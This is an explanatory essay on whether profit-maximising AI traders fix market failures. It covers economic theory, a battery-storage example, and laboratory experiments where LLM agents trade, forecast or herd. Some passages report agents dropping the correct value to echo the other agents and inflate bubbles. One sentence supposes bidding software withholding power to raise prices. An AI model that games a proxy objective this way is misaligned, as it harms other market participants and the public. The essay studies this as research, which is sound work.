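# Can Profit-Seeking AI Correct Social Problems?

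## The claim that profit-seeking AI corrects social problems

Profit-seeking AI is software that a business or an investor runs to make money. The term covers trading programs, algorithms that set rents or rank social media posts, and LLM agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Some people expect these systems to correct social problems as well as enrich their owners. They reason that wherever a society wastes something, somebody could earn money by ending the waste, and software that searches constantly for profit should find many such opportunities. Critics reply that profit is only a stand-in for what a society wants, so software that pursues profit harder can leave people worse off.

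The social value of an activity is the total gains minus the total losses to everyone it affects, including people who take no part in it. A market failure occurs when self-interested trade leaves social value lower than it could be. A correction raises social value by removing a market failure, so a trader who profits from a failure without removing it has not corrected it.

### The argument in four steps

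The argument begins with a gap between what something costs and what it is worth to someone else. For example, a tonne of wheat might cost $200 in one port and $240 in another, and a half-empty ship might carry it from the first to the second for $15. Economists call this misallocation, meaning that resources are in a place where they produce less value than they could elsewhere.

The price gap is a profit opportunity. A merchant who buys a tonne in the cheaper port and sells it in the more expensive one keeps $25.

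The merchant earns the $25 by moving the wheat, which also corrects the misallocation. Buyers in the higher-priced port value that tonne at $240, the people who gave it up valued it at $200, and the voyage used up $15 of fuel and labour, so society also gains $25. As more merchants join in, the price rises in the lower-priced port and falls in the other until only the $15 of freight separates them. At that point, the wheat is no longer misallocated and there is no profit left in moving it. This kind of trading, which earns money from a price gap and in the textbook case closes it, is called arbitrage.

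The last step in the argument is that software can watch thousands of prices, while a merchant can watch only a few ports, and that it can act on gaps too small to be worth a person's time. If closing a gap is a correction, better optimisers make more corrections, and an economy full of profit-seeking AI should have fewer idle resources and fewer mispriced assets than today's.

All of this depends on the merchant's profit matching society's gain, as it did in the wheat example, where both were $25. The older economic literature gives reasons to expect such a match, within limits, but it covers the last step much less.

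### Prices as information

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, wrote that the shipper who fills half-empty steamers and the arbitrageur who gains from local price differences both do useful work. Both act on what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Nobody has all of that knowledge, and much of it never reaches a statistical office, so he thought even a well-meaning central planner could not use it.

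Hayek's example is tin. If a new use for tin appears or a mine closes, the price rises. Tin users elsewhere economise, makers of substitutes produce more, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that lets each producer watch a few pointers, much as an engineer watches dials.

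Hayek claimed less for the price system than some of his admirers do. He wrote that its adjustments are probably never perfect and that it works less well as prices grow more rigid. He was comparing it with central planning, and a market can easily outperform a planner while still leaving large failures. The tin users in his example respond only to the price of tin. If smoke from a smelter settles on a village and the smelter pays nothing for it, the harm does not affect that price.

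The first welfare theorem is the formal counterpart of this intuition. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved its modern form in 1951. It holds that a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. To see why, suppose a rearrangement made Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than the one she chose, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, so the new baskets together are worth more than the old ones. But the firms had already chosen the production plans with the highest value at those prices, so the economy can't produce anything worth more, and the rearrangement is impossible.

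The proof assumes that every buyer and seller takes prices as given, that everything people care about has a market and a price, that traders know what they are trading, and that people always want a little more of something. Even if all of this holds, a Pareto-efficient economy may leave some people destitute. The theorem also doesn't describe how a market reaches equilibrium, or show that adding another clever trader moves an imperfect market closer to it. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for efficiency remains unmet, restoring another can make things worse.

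Hayek objected to this style of theory for a different reason. In his opening paragraph, he stated the condition for an optimum, which is that people must be willing to swap any two goods at the same rate in all their uses. He then said that finding this optimum is not the problem a society faces, because the mathematics assumes that somebody already has the data.

### Friedman on speculation

Milton Friedman made the corresponding argument about prices over time. He argued that profitable speculation reduces price swings, although many people suspect that speculation widens them. *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation* (Stein, 1987) quotes his 1953 claim that calling speculation destabilising is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". Speculators profit by buying when the price is low, which raises it, and selling when the price is high, which lowers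 it. To widen the swings, they would have to buy high and sell low, and they would lose money.

Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) calls this Friedman's Darwinian model and contrasts it with Keynes's picture of the market as a beauty contest. The Becker-Posner Blog (2010), by the economist Gary Becker and the judge Richard Posner, turned the claim into a rule of thumb, with some exceptions, that speculators in competitive markets help the economy when they make money and hurt it when they lose money. It gave the example of oil traders who bought shortly before the peak, pushed a high price higher, and then lost money in the crash.

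The exceptions matter here because profit-seeking AI would add new and capable speculators to markets that already have many. Stein thought the useful question was whether more speculation is better than less, and he built a model in which it can be worse. Suppose wheat is cheap this year, either for a temporary reason such as good weather or for a lasting one such as more farmland. Traders who own silos should store wheat if the cause is the weather, because the price will recover, but not if it is the farmland, because the price will stay low and storage will earn nothing. The silo owners know what the weather was, so they can work out from the price whether farmland has also increased.

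A futures market then opens to speculators who have some rough information about the land. Their trades bring the errors in that information into the price, so the silo owners can no longer tell the state of the land from the price and store the wrong amounts. The speculators also help by spreading risk over more people. But Stein shows that the harm from the less informative price can outweigh this benefit, so that prices swing more and welfare falls, even though every trader is rational and competitive and makes the best use of what he knows.

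In Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, the effect of speculation again depends on how long a disturbance lasts. When shocks to the growth of a country's money supply are temporary, speculators buy the weak currency because they expect it to recover, which steadies the exchange rate, as Friedman said. When the shocks persist, they buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, and the rate swings more. Speculators may also profit by prolonging a bubble, a sustained rise in an asset's price well above the present value of the income it should pay.

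Consumer welfare depends on more than steady prices. Stein points out that in some earlier models, speculation makes prices less stable but leaves consumers better off, because what they want changes over time. Despite these objections, Friedman's argument still holds as a tendency, but we can't conclude from it that a particular program does good because it makes money.

### Who says so today

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, comes close to claiming that profit-seeking AI corrects social problems. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) describes the market economy as "a discovery machine" in which entrepreneurs take high prices as a signal of opportunity and create wealth by driving those prices down. He adds that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." Under a separate heading he calls AI a "universal problem solver", and elsewhere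 he says that more technology can solve any material problem, including environmental damage. The manifesto joins markets and technology in the "techno-capital machine", an upward spiral of innovation, falling prices and new demand. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the essay in a podcast episode that their firm reposted in January 2026.

These claims are about growth and abundance, and the reader has to supply the conclusion that an AI system told to maximise profit will deflate bubbles or clean up pollution as a result. The nearest thing to evidence for that conclusion is a figure Andreessen takes from the economist William Nordhaus, who found that creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it creates and the other 98% goes to the rest of society. If that is right, successful inventors enrich other people far more than themselves. But the figure doesn't measure the losses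 critics have in mind, which fall on people who neither make the technology nor use it.

One critique comes from *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a pro-market economist who has a Chicago doctorate and wrote a free-market textbook. The essay grants that markets made most people in rich countries wealthier than medieval kings, but argues that competition is pushing firms towards an AI that could kill everyone. Its reasoning about ordinary market failures is useful even to readers who doubt its conclusion.

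### Where profit and social value part

The essay's main example is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. A noisy bakery, for example, keeps its neighbours awake. Because it spends nothing on quiet ovens, it can sell cheaper bread. It wins the customers, even those who would prefer a quieter town, because one customer's purchase makes no noticeable difference to the noise. Ronald Coase's argument about harms between private parties suggests that the neighbours might strike a bargain with the bakery. If its smoke spreads over a whole city, there are too many victims for a bargain, but the city government can step in. No government covers all the victims of smoke that spreads over the planet.

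Economists usually list three other kinds of market failure besides externalities. A public good is one that a person can enjoy without using it up and that a seller cannot withhold from people who don't pay. A flood barrier protects every house behind it, so each household would rather let the others buy it. A seller has market power when it is large enough to move the price. It gains by producing less and charging more, and it profits from the gap between price and cost that an entrepreneur in Andreessen's account would rush to close. Unequal information means that one side knows something the other does not, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is faulty. Each of these failures breaks an assumption of the first welfare theorem, and in each a clever program can make money in ways that don't benefit society.

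In such cases, profit is a proxy objective, a measurable target that a person or program pursues in place of what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people pursue it as a target. For example, a hospital told to see every patient within four hours of arrival can meet the target by hiring doctors or by keeping patients waiting in the ambulance, since time spent there doesn't count toward the four hours.

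The point fits in one line of arithmetic. Write V for the social value of an action, P for the profit it brings, and E for its net effect on everyone else. Then

V = P + E.

A program that maximises P gives E no weight. For the last tonne of wheat, E was zero, so raising P raised V by the same amount. When E is negative, the program still acts, and V falls if the harm to others exceeds the profit. A weak optimiser may do little damage, because the easiest ways to earn money are often honest ones, such as baking better bread. A stronger optimiser searches further and is more likely to find actions that raise P by lowering E. A theorem on incomplete proxies gives conditions under which it must find them. A commenter on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* makes the same connection, describing markets as Goodharting for profit.

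E may well be positive, as Nordhaus's figure suggests for new technology, and none of this shows that it is usually negative. But the program's objective doesn't determine its sign, so the sign needs checking case by case.

### Failures that nobody can profit from fixing

Another weak point in the argument is its claim that a gap is a profit opportunity, which is not always true. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) distinguishes inefficient prices from exploitable ones, which people conflate when they talk about "efficient markets". A price is inefficient if an informed person can predict which way it will move on average. It is exploitable only if that person can also make money from the prediction.

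Investors can correct house prices that are too low but not prices that are too high, however clever they are. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who foresee a fall. In the stock market, the managers would borrow shares and sell them, planning to buy them back later for less, and their selling would push the price down at once. Nobody can borrow a house and sell it, so the managers can only stay out while the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. If a house were priced too low, though, any of the managers could buy it.

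Fees can do the same. During the 2016 US presidential election, one betting site put Hillary Clinton's chances at 60% while a larger one put them at 80%. A bettor could in principle have paid 60 cents for a Clinton contract on the first site and 20 cents for a Trump contract on the second, then collected a dollar whoever won, a return of 25%. But the first site charged 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and capped each bet at $850. Yudkowsky estimated that buying only the Clinton contracts there would have earned him an expected profit of little more than $30 after taxes.

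Yudkowsky's harder cases involve no price gap. Suppose researchers pick projects that earn citations and funders pick projects that earn prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither will stay undone. A single altruistic researcher can't fix this because no funder will pay for the work, and a single altruistic funder will struggle to find a researcher. Everyone in this system competes hard, but for citations or prestige rather than to save lives, and Yudkowsky calls such a system inadequate.

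Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, says that *Inadequate Equilibria* contains a mistake that undermines one of its key points. But readers can check the distinction between a wrong price and one that traders can profit from against the rules for shorting a house, without relying on the book.

Markets are efficient only relative to the traders in them, and Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence might well predict prices that no fund manager can. Better optimisers could therefore find inefficiencies that people miss. Software may also cut the costs of searching and bargaining that make some inefficiencies not worth correcting. But even a more intelligent AI can't profit from correcting the price of overpriced houses if nobody can short them, or from saving lives if nobody pays for it.

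### A battery run by bidding software

Electricity storage is a good example of how the pieces work together, because a battery stores power as the silo stores wheat. The owner connects the battery to the grid and lets software bid for it, with the sole instruction to maximise profit. The figures below are illustrative.

At night the software buys 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) for $20. The battery loses some of it, and the next evening the software sells the remaining 0.85 MWh at $50 per MWh, for $42.50, a gain of $22.50. The trade moves power from an hour when it was cheap to an hour when people wanted it more, as expected under the optimistic argument.

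The electricity price does not include the harm done by carbon dioxide. Suppose that a coal plant emits an extra tonne to charge the battery, and that in the evening the battery displaces gas-fired power that would have emitted 0.34 tonnes. The trade adds 0.66 tonnes. If each tonne does $50 of harm, the trade causes $33 of damage and earns $22.50 of profit, so society loses $10.50. If the battery instead charges from surplus solar power that would otherwise be wasted, charging adds no emissions. The evening sale still avoids 0.34 tonnes, worth $17, so with the $22.50 profit society gains $39.50.

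| Source of the charge | Owner's profit | Change in CO2 | Value of the change at $50 a tonne | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $22.50 | +0.66 tonnes | −$33.00 | −$10.50 |
| Surplus solar | $22.50 | −0.34 tonnes | +$17.00 | +$39.50 |

(The solar figure is cautious. It treats the $20 as a real cost, and power that would have gone to waste costs almost nothing to make. Without that cost the gain is $59.50.)

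The owner's profit is the same in both rows, so the software's profit goal doesn't favor either one. Improving the software doesn't help. If better forecasts let it run on coal 300 nights a year instead of 200, the owner's profit rises from $4,500 to $6,750 and society's loss rises from $2,100 to $3,150.

Changing the price does help. Suppose every power plant is charged $50 per tonne and passes the charge on in full. Coal power at night and evening gas power, which emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, would then both cost $70 per MWh. The battery's owner would pay $70 for energy that could be resold for $59.50, losing the same $10.50 that society lost before, so the software would leave the battery idle. Surplus solar would still cost $20, so storing it would earn the owner $39.50. Because the price now includes E, the same program with the same instruction does what society would want.

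*Researchers release findings on energy storage* (2015), a summary from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes a study by Eric Hittinger and Inês Azevedo of 20 locations around the United States over two years. They found that a storage plant caused on average 260 kilograms of CO2 emissions for every MWh it delivered. "If you want to maximize revenue, you increase system emissions," Azevedo said. Storage tended to charge at night from coal and displace cleaner gas in the afternoon, and because it was around 75% efficient, it needed extra coal power to make up its losses.

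The result could hold even for storage that charged only from wind, because another plant has to replace the wind power that would otherwise have gone to other customers. Solar charging avoids this problem only when the power is surplus, meaning that other customers would not have used it.

The study found that emissions rose, as in the coal example, but by less. The example implies about 780 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh delivered, three times the measured average of 260 kilograms. With the measured average, the same calculation gives a harm of about $11 and a net gain to society of about $11, before counting the increases in nitrogen oxide and sulphur dioxide. Profitable trading therefore raised emissions on those grids, but whether it was a net loss depends on the price spread and the harm assigned to each tonne.

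The effect of storage on emissions can also change as the grid does. *Carbon dioxide emissions effects of grid-scale electricity storage* agrees that storage would have raised emissions in US systems at the time of writing, and models when it would start to lower them as a power system cuts its carbon. California has partly made that transition. Microeconomic Insights, a site that explains economics papers to general readers, describes solar plants there that shut down in full sunshine because they produce more than the grid can use. Those are the conditions in the "profitable and harmless" row of the table.

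In California, the difficulty is instead that each battery narrows the price gap from which all batteries profit. Butters, Dorsey and Gowrisankaran (2025) estimate in *Soaking up the Sun* that the first storage unit there would break even by 2024 without subsidies, given a renewable share of 50%. The first 5,000 MWh of storage would lower wholesale prices by 5.6%, and further capacity would lower them by progressively less. They expect little adoption before 2030 without a subsidy or a mandate.

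Stopping there need not be a failure. The wheat merchants were also right to stop when the price gap had shrunk to the cost of freight. Schmalensee, in *Competitive Energy Storage and the Duck Curve*, finds that if no rule caps electricity prices, then in the most important cases competition can sustain the arrangements that minimise expected cost. The case for a subsidy has to rest on a benefit that the price doesn't include, most obviously avoided carbon.

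### Three questions

The battery suggests what to ask of any profit-seeking system that somebody expects to do good.

Profit-seeking software responds to a market failure only when prices reflect it. It responds to the evening shortage of power because the shortage affects the price of electricity, but it does not account for carbon emissions until somebody includes them in the price.

A profit-seeking AI has a financial reason to fix a problem only if its owner earns money from the fix. Knowing the correct price is not enough if nobody can trade on the gap between it and the market price, as with the houses, or if the benefit goes to people who never pay, as with the flood barrier. A battery's owner earns the difference between night and evening electricity prices but, without a carbon charge, earns nothing for cleaner air.

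The owner of many batteries, or of a battery and several gas plants, might earn more by making the failure worse, though the owner of one small battery can't. On an evening when power is scarce, the larger owner could keep some storage idle and sell the rest of its power at a higher price. Bidding software instructed to maximise profit across the whole portfolio could arrive at that plan without anyone suggesting it.

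## AI investors in laboratory bubbles

The battery's owner traded at electricity prices that left out the harm from carbon, whereas in an asset bubble the social problem is the mistaken price itself. Overpriced shares draw savings away from better uses, and people who buy near the top lose money when the price falls. If profit-seeking AI corrects any social problem, it ought to correct this one, because informed traders are supposed to profit from wrong prices.

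Nobody knows the fundamental value of a real company, so economists still argue over whether some past booms were bubbles or reasonable bets on profits that never came. In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the asset's fundamental value by deciding what it pays, so anyone can measure how far the price differs from that value. The experimenter can also run the same market with students, finance professionals or copies of a language model, and compare the results.

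### Models that trade with each other

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a market design well known for producing bubbles among people. Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash, and trades for 30 periods. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash earns 0.7 per period, the same as the average dividend.

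The researchers tested six models by filling markets with 20 copies of a single model and telling each copy to maximise its earnings. They also ran 19 markets with people, a mix of Caltech students, Caltech staff and online participants. They measured the average squared gap between the market price and 14. The last column below shows the square root of that average, which gives a typical gap in units of cash.

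| Traders | Average squared gap from 14 | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 |
| People (average price across markets) | 429.80 | 20.7 |

People mispriced an asset worth 14 by about 21, while the two best models stayed within 1 of its value. The weaker models went wrong in different ways. Prices in Grok-2 markets rose and then crashed, as they do in human markets. Prices in GPT-3.5 markets rose steadily and never crashed. Gemini 1.5 Pro agents let the price fall well below 14, although any of them could have profited by buying.

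These results are fair evidence for the optimistic view, but the instructions stated the buy-back price of 14, which made the right answer easy to find, and copies of one model tend to make similar judgments. So Henning and colleagues also put four agents from each of the six models into one market and ran it three times. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the runs. The third produced a clear bubble, though with a lower peak than the average human market.

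In the mixed markets, the models that had priced the share best on their own did not earn the most. Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents finished with about 690 and 688 units, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 680 and GPT-4o at 671. The differences are small and come from only three markets, so another three might well reverse them. The rules stopped traders from selling shares they didn't own. Like the fund managers who could not short a house, an agent that recognised the bubble could only sell what it held and then stay out of the market.

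### A market that runs on forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, removed trading from the game and let forecasts set the price. They copied an experiment on people that Cars Hommes, who is also one of their co-authors, published with other colleagues in 2008. Six participants each advise a pension fund, which divides its money between a bank account paying 5% per period and a share paying an average dividend of 3. An adviser's only task is to forecast the share's price over 50 periods. The higher the forecast, the more of the share the fund buys, so high forecasts raise the price:

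price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The fundamental value is 60, because 3 is 5% of 60. If all six advisers forecast 60, the price is 63 / 1.05, which is 60, and the forecasts come true.

A bubble is hard to sustain in this market because it needs advisers who keep forecasting further rises. At a price of 200, the dividend of 3 is a return of only 1.5%, while the bank pays 5%. The price stays at 200 only if the average forecast for the next period is 207. If everyone forecasts 200, the price falls to about 193 and begins to slide back towards 60.

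Advisers know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could work out the 60. They don't know the price equation, how many other advisers there are, or what the others forecast. Each earns points for accuracy:

points = 1,300 − (1,300 / 49) × error²

A perfect forecast earns 1,300, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing. The experimenters reject forecasts above 1,000, but an adviser learns this only by trying to exceed the limit.

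Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. By that test, five of the six human markets had bubbles. The price averaged about 204 over the whole experiment, and its peaks averaged about 790.

The researchers then replaced the people with six copies of one model, and repeated this for 15 models. Three models matched the textbook prediction. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept the price at or very near 60, and Gemini-3-Flash agents forecast exactly 60 every time.

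Bubbles formed in markets of agents from five models. They appeared in every run with o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think or Qwen3-14B, and in 40% of runs with Qwen3-32B. With OLMO-Think, prices peaked at about 954 on average, almost the highest price that the limit on forecasts allows. These bubbles mostly grew by more than 5% a period, the rate at which a bubble could sustain itself among perfectly rational investors. But o3's bubbles seldom grew that fast, and they burst quickly.

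The other seven models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini, formed no bubbles but didn't settle on the right price either. At least 79% of their agents made forecasts with a statistically detectable bias. GPT-4o Mini markets, for example, overpriced the share by 26% on average.

Saxena and colleagues scored the models on three tests of scientific and mathematical ability to see why some produced bubbles and others did not. Bubbles came from models of middling ability that also extrapolated trends aggressively. The weakest models extrapolated too gently to start a bubble, and the strongest generally worked out the fundamental value. The models in between could fit a steepening curve to past prices, and when they did, they rarely mentioned the fundamental value.

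An experiment on Qwen3-14B supports this. The model's markets formed bubbles in all 20 runs with its reasoning mode on, and in none of the 40 runs with it off and everything else the same. More reasoning therefore made this model's markets much worse, even though the most capable models did best. According to the optimistic argument, better optimisers should make more corrections, but here that holds only near the top of the capability range.

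Some of the better models may have done well partly because the experiment was in their training data. When shown the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could all name the 2008 paper. Recognising the experiment was not enough to price the share correctly, since o3 still formed a bubble in every run. But the successful models might do less well in a market that was not in their training data.

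### Bubbles in half the mixed markets

Real markets won't consist of copies of one model, so Saxena and colleagues built a market from six different ones: two that always formed bubbles on their own (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that formed none but forecast with a bias (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that priced the share correctly (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash). They ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

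A bubble formed in 26 of the 50 runs. In 15 runs the price barely moved, usually staying close to 60, and in 9 it fluctuated without reaching bubble levels. In 6 of the bubble runs, the large swings came only after 25 fairly calm periods, so early calm was a poor guide to later prices. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers did not make the market predictable. At the lowest setting, a bubble still formed in 11 of 20 runs.

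The researchers tried only one mixture of this kind, so "about half" is not an estimate of the chance of a bubble in AI markets generally. The more telling result is that the two models that had priced the share correctly by themselves joined in the bubble in some runs, where the price rose higher than it could have if both had kept forecasting 60.

### Why a good forecaster follows the trend

The scoring rule explains why. Suppose five agents steadily forecast 200, and a sixth works out that the share is worth 60 and forecasts 60. The average forecast is about 176.7, and the price is about 171. The sixth agent's forecast is off by 111, so it earns nothing.

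Suppose the agent forecasts 192 instead. The average rises to about 198.7 and the price ends up near 192. The forecast is almost perfect, so the agent earns the maximum of 1,300. The price, which was 111 above the fundamental value, is now 132 above it.

| Sixth agent's forecast | Price | Gap from 60 | Sixth agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 171 | 111 | 0 |
| 192 | about 192 | 132 | 1,300 |

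The agent has understood the other five correctly, and so the forecast that earns it points also widens the mispricing. It could not have burst the bubble by sacrificing those points, because its forecast counts for only a sixth of the average. Even a forecast of zero would leave the price at about 162.

Saxena and colleagues tested a similar case by placing one GPT-5 Mini or one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, which follow trends. Every such market formed a bubble. Both models began by forecasting the fundamental value of 60 but stopped when this earned them little. GPT-5 Mini shifted gradually, first mixing the fundamental value with the trend and then relying on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash's written justifications soon focused on what the other agents were likely to forecast, and it based its own forecasts on that.

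| Sixth agent | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak | Sixth agent's average points per period | Average for the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320.1 | 405.8 |

Gemini-3-Flash made the bubble steeper and earned more than the agents around it, while GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubble and earned less. A firm that chose between the two models by earnings would choose the one that made the market more volatile.

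Gemini-3-Flash had an advantage, since its justifications sometimes included the price equation, which is not in the instructions. How much harm it did is also debatable. The two time columns add up to about 12 periods for the bubble to rise and fall halfway back with Gemini-3-Flash, and about 18 with GPT-5 Mini. Saxena and colleagues stress Gemini-3-Flash's sharper swings, but its bubble was also over sooner. If the harm comes from the time people spend investing at a false price, GPT-5 Mini's gentler bubble might be worse.

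A larger limitation is that the game rewards accurate forecasts and involves no trading. A real trader who knew that a share priced at 200 was worth 60 could sell it, so the experiment doesn't test Friedman's claim about speculators. The task is closer to that of an analyst or adviser whose clients judge each forecast against next month's price. Henning and colleagues ran markets that did reward trading, and prices in most of them stayed much closer to the fundamental value, but they used different models and revealed that value to them.

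### Copying other investors

Investors can also distort a price by ignoring what they know and copying each other, which economists call herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve system, tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with agents from four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro).

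An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and each gets a private signal about the value that is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades, and a computerised market maker adjusts the price after each one. The traders state beforehand what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. If a trader would buy in both cases, its signal does not affect its decision.

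In one version, the market maker treats every trade as informative, so the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. Traders therefore do best by always buying on a good signal and selling on a bad one. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models traded the same way regardless of their signal in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals. When the models did this, they always traded against the crowd.

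In another version, the market maker assumes that most trades are random and moves the price slowly. Here the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The professionals bought or sold regardless of their signal in 12% of decisions, which the models never did. These figures suggest that AI investors would produce fewer bubbles caused by herding.

The models' explanations are less reassuring. In nearly two thirds of them, the model estimated the asset's value from its own signal and ignored the earlier trades. One explanation was that the agent would buy at 15.52 even on a bad signal, because a bad signal implies an average value of 30. But the last four traders had all sold, which suggests that they had bad signals too. The models avoided herding largely because they overlooked information that a better investor would use.

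Using that information sometimes means joining the herd. Suppose the first two traders buy in the version where the price adjusts slowly, raising it only from 50 to about 58. The third trader knows that nearly all trades come from informed people, so the two purchases probably reflect two good signals. A bad signal of its own would roughly cancel one of those, and the asset would still be worth about 69 on average. The third trader should therefore buy at 58 whichever signal it gets.

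Herding of this kind was the best policy in 37% of the decisions the models faced in the slow-price version, and they never took it. Hansen and Lee then added a line to the prompt that told the models whenever following the herd was optimal. The models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. (Nova Pro still never did it.)

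The added line gave the models the answer. Simply asking for profit hardly changed their behaviour, whether Hansen and Lee described a model as a professional trader trained to maximise profits or made each unit of payoff worth a million pounds. The added line stands in for the tuning that a financial firm would probably do before trusting a model with money. If so, the low rate of herding applies to general-purpose models without that tuning, and owners who want higher returns have a reason to train their models to herd more.

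Hansen and Lee see benefits as well as harms in rational herding. A rational herd brings scattered information into the price sooner. When depositors leave an insolvent bank because better-informed depositors are leaving, they are right to go, and their departure exposes the problem while regulators may still have time to act. Economists call this market discipline, and it works only if depositors can tell an insolvent bank from a sound one. Herding can also make prices swing more in the short run, carry them past the right level, or spread to other markets. And each trader who joins the herd keeps its own signal out of the price. In the example, the third trader's purchase moves the price towards 69, but nobody else learns that its signal was bad.

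In another test, Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision backwards, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as before. A thousand funds running the same model would all make such a mistake at once, which could harm a market far more than one trader making it alone.

### Runs on a fund

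Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied investors who can hurt each other by leaving. Their model fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 decide whether to take their money out early. Anyone who leaves receives 1. The fund's assets are hard to sell in a hurry, so it has to sell 1.25 worth of them to pay that 1, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

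(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the economy.

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, which is more than the 1 from leaving. If the other 29 investors leave, staying pays only about 0.79, so the last investor should leave too. Either outcome can sustain itself, although everyone is better off when all stay. Leaving wastes money whenever θ is above 0.5, but staying is the better choice regardless of what others do only when θ is above roughly three quarters.

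Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor in this game. Q-learning agents are programs that learn by trial and error which action works best in each situation. They had 500,000 rounds to learn. The LLM investors were separate calls to a version of DeepSeek's R1, which reasoned from a written description of the game.

The Q-learning agents all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above, so wasteful runs occurred only in a narrow band. The LLM investors had identical instructions but split in the uncertain middle range. Some expected the others to stay and stayed themselves. Others assumed even odds, or prepared for the worst, and left.

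The comparison reversed when the researchers added the risk of default, making θ the probability that the fund's investments return 2 rather than nothing. The average return is the same as before, so investors who care only about the average should not change their behaviour. The LLM investors didn't, but the Q-learning agents left far too often, even at values of θ where the theory rules out a general run. Anand and colleagues call this a "hot stove effect". After a few large losses, a program stops staying in the fund, so it never gets the results that would show that staying is profitable on average. When investors saw only a noisy signal of θ, the Q-learning agents were again biased towards leaving, while the LLM investors followed the theory closely.

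These failures call for different remedies. A Q-learning agent that flees a healthy fund loses money for its owner, so better software would benefit both the owner and the other investors. At θ = 0.6, however, an investor who expects everyone else to leave is right to leave too, and a better program would make the same choice. A change in the fund's rules that works like the carbon charge on the battery could help there. If investors who left bore the cost of the hurried sale, staying would pay 2θ whatever the others did, so no one would need to leave just because they expected others to.

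### The age of the models

None of these four papers tested a model released in 2026. The newest models that Henning and colleagues tested date from late 2024, and the newest that Hansen and Lee used came out in early 2025. Anand and colleagues used a version of R1 from May 2025. Saxena and colleagues tested models released up to the end of 2025, but several of their OpenAI and Google models are sold as smaller, cheaper versions.

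Some of the results are probably out of date already. The colour mistake disappeared within one generation of Claude, and more capable models seem able to work out a fundamental value of 60. But the reward for forecasting 192 depends only on the scoring rule and the other five agents, so a more capable forecaster should find that number sooner.

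## Speculators who profit by prolonging a bubble

Unlike the laboratory forecasters, a real trader can sell a share she knows is overpriced, and Friedman's argument depends on traders doing so. Since 1990, economists have worked out several reasons why a well-informed trader might hold the share instead, or even buy more. None of these reasons depends on the trader making a mistake, so the same incentives would apply to cleverer trading software.

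### Buying ahead of the crowd

Some investors follow trends, buying after a price has risen and selling after it has fallen. They may expect the trend to continue, or have standing orders to sell if the price drops below some level. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990), Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed how a speculator can profit from such investors. She buys before they do, so that her purchases start the trend, and then sells to them.

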